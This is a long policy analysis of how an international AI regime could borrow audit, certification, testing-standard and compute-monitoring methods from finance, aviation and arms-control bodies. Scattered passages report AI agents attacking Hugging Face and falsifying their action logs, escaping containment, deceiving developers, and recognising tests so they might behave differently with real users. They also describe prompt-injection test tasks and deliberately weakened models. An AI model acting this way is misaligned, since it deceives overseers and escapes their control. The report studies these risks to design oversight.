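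Thailand's experience shows how audits and national enforcement work together. ICAO publicly raised a serious safety concern about Thailand's regulator in June 2015, and that December the FAA stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand then rechecked its airlines' licences. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's full rating until 2025. A national regulator can therefore be stricter than the international auditor whose standards it uses.

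Some aviation laws also go largely unenforced. Pakistan required its pilots to pass written exams, but in 2020 its aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots had apparently paid someone else to take them. Officials later cleared some of the pilots. The suspected cheating emerged during a crash investigation and a domestic inquiry, years after ICAO's auditors had reviewed the country.

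### Chemical and nuclear treaties: national authorities and foreign inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to ban chemical weapons in its own criminal law and to set up a national authority. This authority collects declarations from chemical companies and deals with the treaty's international body, the OPCW, whose inspectors check the declarations on site. Under an AI agreement, a similar authority could receive incident reports from developers and pass on the serious ones.

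Nearly every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a national authority, but around 2020, more than twenty years after the treaty took effect, only about 60% had legislation covering all the main measures. Members have done much better at destroying weapons, and in 2023 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes they had declared. Missing laws matter little in a country with hardly any chemical industry, but missing AI laws would matter more if developers could easily rent computing power there.

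The treaty's worst known failure was deliberate cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons for destruction. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used such weapons in 2017 and 2018. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. A national authority can't expose violations by its own government.

Nuclear inspectors depend on national records too. Under the standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a country without nuclear weapons must keep an accounting system for all its nuclear material. The agency checks these accounts with its own measurements and inspections, so it does not have to build a separate system for every reactor. The quality of the national systems varies, and the agency has reported that some national authorities lack the powers, staff or independence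 from plant operators that they need.

Good accounts also don't show whether a government has left material out of them. Inspectors found no serious problem with Iraq's declared material in the 1980s, but after the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and wider access. Even with these powers, it concluded for 2022 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 74 of the 134 countries that had both the protocol and a standard agreement. It had found no sign of diversion in the other 60, but had not finished checking for undeclared material.

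### Trager's proposal: certify countries

Oxford researcher Trager (2026) proposes an international body for AI, modelled on those for finance, aviation and shipping, in a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December. Its members would agree on safety standards and write them into national law. The body would certify countries that met the standards and identify those that did not. Members would trade in AI technology only with certified countries. Companies would not have to admit international inspectors.

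The standards might forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside evaluations of frontier models. They might also allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and only if people could stop the process. In 2023, Trager and colleagues set out one version of the national rules, under which governments would license frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre that served an unlicensed developer could lose its own licence.

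The body would not need a treaty. FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration by the G7, a group of rich democracies. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Trager thinks governments could set up an AI body the same way within months. In the United States, this would avoid the two-thirds Senate vote needed for a treaty, but it would not require companies to report incidents. For that, Congress would still have to pass a law, or the president would have to find the power in an existing one.

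Common standards without reviews or penalties have a poor record. In 2021, 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics. But Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026), by an official who oversaw the drafting of the recommendation, describes implementation as uneven, particularly on transparency and accountability. Trager's trade rules are meant to prevent this. Members could refuse AI products from countries without certification and stop supplying those countries with chips, cloud services and the most capable models. For example, the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea its memory chips.

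Trager and colleagues would go further by making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Members would not need the political will to punish each breach, because the restrictions would already be in national law and would apply unless a government acted to avoid them. But members would find it harder to agree on such a rule, and if one large market left, others could follow.

How well trade works as an incentive depends on what the standards cost. Suppose a country's AI companies earn $50 billion a year from foreign customers, and certified countries account for a share s of this. If the country treats its companies' losses as its own, meeting the standards pays when:

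50s > annual cost in billions of dollars

Reporting incidents might cost companies a combined $0.1 billion a year, so certified countries would need to provide only 0.2% of the foreign revenue. If the standards delayed new models at a cost of $30 billion, those countries would need to provide 60%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a fairly small group of countries could make incident reporting worthwhile, while a standard that seriously slowed developers would need countries that make up most of the world market.

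A group of middle-sized powers might be large enough to start. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by LaForge and Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and EU members to make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. The idea has some political support. In September 2026 the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

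Refusing to trade would hurt these countries too. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to leading models in June 2026, and few governments would let that happen to their own businesses over a missing incident report. Chip exporters have similar doubts. The Netherlands joined an American-led pact on chip supply chains in June 2026, and in the same week lobbied against a bill in Congress that could stop the Dutch company ASML from selling some of its machines to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). In November a Dutch minister objected that the bill would put European industry at a disadvantage (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The Dutch might object less to restrictions they had helped design, but ASML would still lose the sales.

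Standards could also become outdated. Ho and colleagues, who considered a similar organisation in 2023, expected it to struggle to keep up with AI. Trager responds that FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is fast for an international body, but the attacks gave its members an unusually strong reason to agree.

### Belfield's alternative: an agency backed by chips

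Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would set standards and help countries benefit from AI. It would also monitor individual companies and data centres, a task Trager's body would leave to national regulators. The agency would start with simple checks on whether companies had published what they promised, then monitor chips remotely, and eventually perhaps inspect the largest data centres. Belfield expects this to take a long time, since the IAEA agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded.

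Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use access to chips as an incentive to comply. Members could export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that followed the AI agency's rules, and a country that lost access could regain it by complying. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar condition, allowing members to export nuclear material and equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards.

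Chips have some advantages over uranium for this purpose. Several steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the main list of nuclear-related exports has at least six manufacturers. Advanced chips also become outdated quickly, so a country can't stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. The chips concerned make up less than 1% of high-end chips, which limits the effect on ordinary trade.

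The two proposals overlap more than their models suggest. Trager would also restrict chip exports, and Trager and colleagues would let a small country ask the international body to monitor companies on its behalf. The proposals differ mainly in whom international officials may check. Governments worried about industrial espionage would find Trager's version easier to accept, because sensitive information could stay with their own regulators. Belfield's agency would be better able to detect careless or dishonest national regulators.

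Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, partly because of the chip controls. That agency would leave out one of the two countries with the most advanced developers. The proposal also depends on Washington keeping the controls, because an agency can't offer chips as a reward for compliance to a country that can already buy them. Belfield thought the controls had lasting support from both parties, but Trump's decision to license sales of the H200 chip to China makes it less certain that Washington will keep them.

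### Would reviewers mark down a great power?

On 1 December 2026, FATF published a review of the United States, one of its founding members, based on a visit in March. The assessors called the American system "mature and highly capable" and rated it well on nine of eleven outcomes. They gave the lowest rating to the other two, the transparency of company ownership and the supervision of professions such as lawyers and estate agents. Pycraft quotes their criticism that the government had not shown why the narrower reporting rule was proportionate to the risks.

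FATF's reviewers will criticise a great power publicly and in some detail, but FATF did not put the United States on its grey list. The country's good ratings on nine outcomes may explain this better than favouritism does, and a smaller country with the same results might also have avoided the list. The United States must still report back more often and has three years to complete the recommended actions, including ending the exemption for Americans. The Treasury's announcement emphasised that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the US system.

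The rating for ownership was also low in 2016. In between, FATF raised an American rating on the subject to recognize progress, as AMLP Forum's *fatf publishes follow up report analysing the united states progress* records. FinCEN then removed most of the reporting that Congress had introduced. FATF's criticism may have helped pass the law, but it did not stop an administration with other priorities from undoing it.

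FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and FATF (2026) still lists it as suspended. But Russia is not on FATF's black list, which contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Nuclear inspection is lighter for great powers too, because the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to the IAEA.

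Aviation offers a better model for dealing with a powerful country. The United States scored about 90% in an ICAO audit, but its regulator, the FAA, let Boeing employees do much of the work of approving the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, European regulators followed the next day, and the FAA did so on 13 March. Foreign regulators could stop one dangerous product without declaring the whole American system unsafe or waiting for ICAO to do so.

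An AI body could allow the same kind of response. All-or-nothing certification would be hard to use against the United States or China, because the break in trade would hurt every member. A regulator could more credibly refuse a single model whose developer had hidden an incident, or require extra tests for models from a country with a weak reporting law. Reviewers could then publish an honest rating without setting off a trade war.

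### Checking laws when conduct stays hidden

Trager argues that inspectors are unnecessary, using incident reporting as an example. The body would only have to read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents. Such reading would be enough for the statute, and reviewers could also have found FinCEN's exemption in published rules. It would be less reliable where a government regulates through unpublished instructions, and the American framework for testing frontier models before release is unpublished.

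Reviewers also can't tell from reading the law whether companies obey it. FATF's gap between 76% and 21% is a warning for AI reviewers, who would have less evidence than FATF's assessors do. Banks keep records of transactions, and countries can show how many launderers they have convicted. If an AI regulator has received no incident reports, the companies it supervises may be very careful, or they may not be reporting their incidents.

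Reviewers could learn more by comparing the regulator's files with incidents that came to light in other ways, such as through victims, journalists or foreign governments. Suppose they find 20 incidents like this, and the regulator already had reports of 12 of them. Companies then seem to report about 60% of incidents:

12 ÷ 20 = 60%

If the regulator has 30 reports in total, the country probably had about 50 incidents (30 ÷ 0.6), about 20 of which companies did not report. The true number could well be higher, because companies have more reason to report an incident that outsiders are likely to discover anyway, so the sample would overstate how often they report.

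This method works only for incidents that someone outside the company can notice. A firm may find out if an agent breaks into its servers, but if an agent deceives its developer and stays inside the developer's network, even the developer may not have an accurate record. According to Trager, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to falsify the logs of their actions. The body Trager proposes would therefore also collect data from compute providers and arrange for leading developers to share information directly. Those arrangements go beyond checking laws and would need some form of verification if a government had a reason to protect its own companies.

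A government that hides its own projects is an even harder problem. Trager and colleagues limited their proposal to civilian AI because they expected military agreements to take longer. A country could therefore pass every review of its reporting law while its armed forces had incidents that civilian regulators never heard about.

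## Technical standards and model evaluations for both levels

Two regulators can enforce the same rule only if they measure the same thing. Suppose Korean and Canadian law both forbid companies from releasing models that could help someone make a biological weapon. If their regulators test for this differently, one may clear a model that the other bans, even if both apply the rule honestly. A treaty would have the same problem with more countries involved.

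### From a test to a certificate

A measurement becomes a legal duty in four steps, with different organisations responsible for each:

1. Researchers develop a test method, which is a set of tasks with rules for running and scoring them. National AI institutes do much of this work for frontier models, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
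2. A standards body turns the method into a technical standard. ISO and the IEC write standards for worldwide use. In Europe two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them through a joint committee on AI called JTC 21.
3. A government refers to the standard in its law. The European Commission requests a standard, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard".
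4. The company or an independent certifier checks a product against the standard and issues a declaration or certificate. Other countries may agree to accept it.

Countries can coordinate at the third step without a treaty if each puts the same standard into its own law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a form of "regulatory interoperability". World Trade Organization rules encourage it by normally requiring members to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. But those rules concern goods, and it is unclear how far they apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

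The fourth step usually needs an agreement. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts certificates from another country's certifiers, so a company doesn't have to repeat the tests. The AI Act lets certifiers in a foreign country do the work of European ones if that country has such an agreement with the EU. But there are few certificates to recognise yet, because the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems check their own systems and creates no certificate for frontier models.

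About 30 countries recognise each other's certificates for secure IT products under the Common Criteria, but in general only up to a fairly basic level of testing. Governments could well treat AI the same way, accepting a foreign certificate for a company's record-keeping long before one stating that a model does not help people make weapons. Britain and Canada are still some way from accepting each other's AI certificates, but they agreed in October 2026 to develop compatible AI security standards "to enable recognition" of good practices, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026).

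### Europe's late standards

The EU relies on standard-setting more than anyone else, and the work is more than a year late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects. These include risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to The European Files. The two bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the only harmonised standard so far is the one on quality management.

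In 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk AI because the standards were not ready. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) adds that several member states were also late in choosing regulators and certifiers, so finished standards alone would not have been enough to meet the original dates.

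The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It instead refers developers to the Code of Practice, which doesn't carry the same legal presumption of compliance as standards would.

### The institutes' network and the G20

The institutes that develop test methods have their own international network. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said CAISI would use the network to advocate for American interests as well as good measurement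 (NIST, 2026).

China is not a member, but there is some interest there in the same work. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want countries to coordinate safety evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. Their report comes from a committee of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China.

The network finished its first guidance in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it is meant for independent evaluators. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests of what a model can do, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It leaves out several kinds of test that a treaty on catastrophic risk would need:

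- tests of AI agents, although much of the advice also applies to them
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, compared with something like an internet search

The network plans to work on agents next.

Britain wants to bring standards to the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI will publish details of new international standards before the group meets in Miami in December 2026. The standards are for discussion, so no country would have to adopt them.

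The G20 may be hard to persuade. In September all its members, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a set of non-binding American guidelines. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the principles urge governments to avoid creating new AI regulators and to consider the cost of delaying products. A shared way of testing models could fit within those guidelines, but requiring models to pass the test before release might not. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

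### One model, three sets of results

Governments, companies and researchers increasingly use their own methods, which makes their results hard to compare, as Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* points out. The institutes have measured how large the differences can be. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone could download. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores, in percent:

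| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after the teams compared code | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The 6.5-point gap on GSM8K came from small technical choices. The teams had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. Once they shared code and records, Singapore's score rose by more than six points. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, more than their margins of error combined.

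No team made a mistake on SQuAD2.0, but the American team scored more than nine points higher than the British team because it asked the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions. The other two teams gave the model basic instructions.

In early 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, on testing in different languages. In the third, institutes from nine members of the network tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. One part covered fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and an agent passed by refusing. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions, which it had to ignore.

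The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller model averaged 23%. Some failures had little to do with safety, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by using its tools incorrectly. A more competent model could therefore earn a better safety score without being more cautious.

Two other models graded the agents, and people checked the grades. The better grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other disagreed on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, though for Mandarin both were stricter than people. A treaty that relied on automated grading could therefore favour models tested in some languages over others.

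Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, so this part provides little evidence about differences between teams. The cybersecurity part provides more encouraging evidence. British, European and Australian teams ran two models through hacking exercises from a common starting point, then varied the settings. The choice of test had the largest effect. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the models.

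### If a treaty used a test score

A treaty might put extra duties on any model that scores above 80% on a test of a dangerous skill. If the results resembled those on SQuAD2.0, the American institute would apply the duties and the British and Singaporean institutes would not. A government that wanted to protect its own developers could give the model only basic instructions and report the low score, without falsifying anything.

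The network's guidance recommends always scoring answers the same way but is more flexible about how evaluators obtain them. Identical instructions make results easier to repeat, but they may suit one model better than another and so understate what the second can do. For a dangerous skill, a treaty could count the highest score that any approved institute obtained, provided that others could reproduce it. One team's success is good evidence that the model has the skill even if another team failed, since the second team may not have tried hard enough.

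The text would also have to say how many attempts count. In the hacking exercises, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in one test on some attempts but failed them on others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt:

Chance of at least one success in ten attempts: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The same model would score 20% under one rule and 89% under the other. The 89% figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying, and the 20% figure is more relevant if a single failure would expose the attacker.

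Small tests add random error. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so a treaty would need either much larger tests or a limit set well below the level that worries its members. It would also need a way to replace tests, because GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to separate the best models by 2024, and models that have seen a test's questions during training can score higher than they should.

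Sharing code and records resolved most of the disagreement over GSM8K, but rival governments would find it harder to share them for a test about biological weapons. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute favours openness about methods while withholding dangerous data. Treaty members could have a few trusted specialists from several countries run the most sensitive tests together, but the other members would have to accept results they could not fully check.

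### Compute thresholds and how they age

Because test scores are still so unreliable, laws use training compute to decide which developers face extra duties. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text needs:

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and far below California's 10²⁶. A model of the same size would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold.

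The result depends on which parameters one counts, because many models use only some of them for each token. A model with 400 billion parameters that used 40 billion per token would need 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same text. Counting all the parameters would give a figure ten times as large, which is over the EU's threshold. The smaller figure is closer to the amount of arithmetic the chips perform.

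The EU and California both count the compute used in later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can take a lot of compute. If a model used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to learn from text and another 2 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, the total would exceed the EU's threshold. Neither the EU nor California counts the compute a model uses to answer customers after its release, although a model that reasons for longer can often solve harder problems.

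Compute thresholds become outdated because developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. At the threefold yearly improvement in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cited, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train when the EU published the AI Act in July 2024 would take about 7 × 10²³ by December 2026, well below the Act's threshold. Cheaper chips also let more companies train models above the threshold, including some no longer close to the frontier. A government that wants to regulate models above a fixed level of danger should therefore lower its threshold over time, while one that wants to regulate only the leading developers may need to raise it.

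The European Commission can change the EU's threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period they can extend. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the stricter category, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong there. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

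A treaty can allow some changes without ratification, as the Montreal Protocol does with adjustments. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure for technical changes, including changes to its lists of chemicals. A change recommended by its executive council is approved unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case all the members decide. Even so, new entries for the Novichok nerve agents took effect only in June 2020, more than two years after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. On the estimate above, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by more than a factor of ten in that time.

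Negotiators could instead write a yearly reduction in the threshold into the treaty, so that a state that wanted to keep it unchanged would have to win a vote. This would suit a treaty that limits danger, but it would be a mistake if efficiency improved more slowly, because the rules would gradually cover harmless models.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring the model itself by its perplexity, an idea from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

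Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a language model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

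A limit based on perplexity has some advantages over one based on compute. If a developer finds a more efficient way to train, the model's perplexity improves even if training compute stays the same, so the limit would not become outdated in the same way. Measuring perplexity also takes little compute and does not depend on a grader's opinion. Laboratories would still have to agree on which text to use and how to compare models that divide it into tokens differently.

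Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

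Companies normally want high test scores, but a limit would give them an incentive to cheat by making their models look weak. A developer could train a model to predict the chosen text slightly worse without losing much of its practical ability. Tests for dangerous skills have the same weakness.

Kaplan's objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity as the only limit. Perplexity might still work as one of several warning signs, along with compute and tests of practical tasks, any one of which would be enough to require a closer examination. Public institutes would be better placed to choose the measures than OpenAI and Anthropic, which would both be subject to the limit.

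### Slow drafting, company influence and models that recognise tests

The Commission requested its AI standards two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The first harmonised standard arrived 41 months after the request, and it covers how companies organise their work, which changes more slowly than models do. A detailed test of frontier models would probably be obsolete before a standards committee finished writing it. Governments could put lasting requirements in the standard, such as who may run a test and what they must record, and leave the tests themselves to guidance that institutes revise every few months. Legislators would then have to trust officials with the details that determine which models pass.

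Companies also have a large role in writing the rules for their own products. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says the technology industry dominates the European committees. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports the group's finding that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society. A campaigner told Euronews (2025) that the EU was using standards to implement fundamental rights requirements for the first time, and called it "deeply problematic" to delegate this to a private body.

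The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defends the process, saying that transparency is a key principle for standards organisations and that every meeting begins with a reminder of their code of conduct. But the public cannot read the committee's agendas and minutes. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The EU's highest court has ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished harmonised standards, but the European Ombudsman notes that the court did not decide whether this extends to drafting documents.

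Standards committees need people who understand AI systems, and many of those people work for companies. The risk from company influence is greatest where a standard settles a question of values, such as how much bias is acceptable, because a company that follows a weak standard gains the same legal presumption of compliance as one that follows a strong standard. International standards bodies can also leave out whole countries. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) calls for wider access to these bodies, especially for poorer countries. Public money for travel and membership fees would help, as would sending more experts from the national institutes.

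Even a well-written test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Seah and colleagues found at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation. One agent agreed to create a fake identity and apply for an American Social Security number, then described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. It may have complied because the task didn't seem real, in which case the test made it look more dangerous than it was. A model could also behave well because it recognised a test, then act differently with real users.

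Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tasks and tools, which would make tests harder for agents to recognise. They used simulated tools partly to avoid causing harm outside the test. After the agent escapes of 2026, evaluators who connect an agent to real systems need much stronger containment.

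## Monitoring AI development and incidents

A regulator can test only the models it knows about. Governments therefore need information about compute, to see who could be training a powerful model, and about incidents, to learn what has already gone wrong. Compute information comes mainly from chip sellers, data centres and electricity companies, while incident reports come mainly from developers and the people their models harm. Incident reports need to arrive faster, because a warning about an escaped AI agent may be worthless after a few days, whereas a compute record can still be useful if it arrives a month late.

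### Five ways to track compute

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Who may lawfully collect it | Would a foreign state trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | Developers who own their chips | The provider, and a government whose law lets it demand them | Not much, because the provider or its government could alter them |
| Customer checks | Who the customer is and what it says it will do | Front companies, and what the customer actually runs | The provider, as a condition of service | Only if it trusts the other country's supervision |
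| Chip registry | Who bought each chip and where it should be | Smuggled chips, and those sold before the registry began | The exporting country, and any country for chips on its soil | Partly, if sellers' and buyers' records match |
| Power use | Sites with a large, steady load | Small sites, and those with their own generators | Utilities, and governments that can require their data | Only with access to the meters |
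| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Any state with satellites or the money to buy images | Yes, because it can take its own |

Billing records are the easiest data to start monitoring with, because compute providers already keep them to charge customers and detect fraud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that software can also use providers' data to guess what a customer is running. Classifiers trained on data from an MIT supercomputer recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and how busy the chips were.

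That figure applies only where providers cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise training as other work, and accuracy falls when a developer spreads a training run over several providers. Even 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose a scientific computing centre runs 10,000 large jobs a year, of which 200 are AI training, and the classifier is right about 95% of each kind. It would flag:

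AI training: 200 × 0.95 = 190

Other work: 9,800 × 0.05 = 490

Only 28% of the flagged jobs would be AI training. A regulator could use the flags to decide which customers to question, but it would need better evidence to penalise anyone.

In customer checks modeled on banking rules, the provider finds out who really owns the customer's business, who runs it, and how it plans to use the chips. President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, also required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers.

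A customer can get around billing records and customer checks by using several providers. For example, a developer that rented 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP from each of three companies would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ in total, exceeding the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ while staying below it at each company. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at code or data. If the first warning came at a quarter of the threshold, all three companies would issue one. Someone would still have to notice that the warnings concerned the same customer, which is harder if the data centres are in different countries.

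For now, regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer says it used for training.

A chip registry would track chips instead of customers. The United States is well placed to start one because American companies design most advanced chips, and its officials can already review export documents. But chips often pass through server builders, distributors and resellers before they reach a data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that tracking chips owned by a foreign company may be impractical without a formal agreement with its government, because officials would need the company's records and perhaps access to its buildings. American record-keeping rules also don't generally cover inventory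 logs. Only some specially approved foreign data centres must keep these logs and report twice a year.

People can fake a registry entry too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. By Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. An official who only compared serial numbers with a list would have found nothing wrong.

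### What outsiders can find

If a government hides a data centre, other countries have to find it without that government's help. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It searched only for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

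Epoch did much better at identifying owners, tracing 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to a company. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain at most roughly a million chips, which would still be very large.

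Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Their cooling equipment distinguishes them from other buildings. A site of this size might cover only 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, and few American commercial buildings that small have a cooling tower. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

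The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, whose software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is limited and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. They think that if a government disguised a site, outsiders could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

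Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137. A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as an ordinary medium-sized business. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power data would lead investigators to the wrong kind of site.

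Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training needs less compute, finding hidden capacity is the first part of monitoring to fail. They compare it with two other tasks, ensuring that known data centres follow the rules and that new chips go only to known data centres. Both become more expensive when the compute limit falls, because more sites and people have to be monitored. But inspectors still know where to begin, since they have a list of chips or can watch the few factories that make them. A search for hidden sites has no such starting point, and as the sites get smaller, they become harder to recognise and more buildings could contain one.

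If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, as the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues assumes, a site with 1,000 of them could reach the EU's threshold in under four months:

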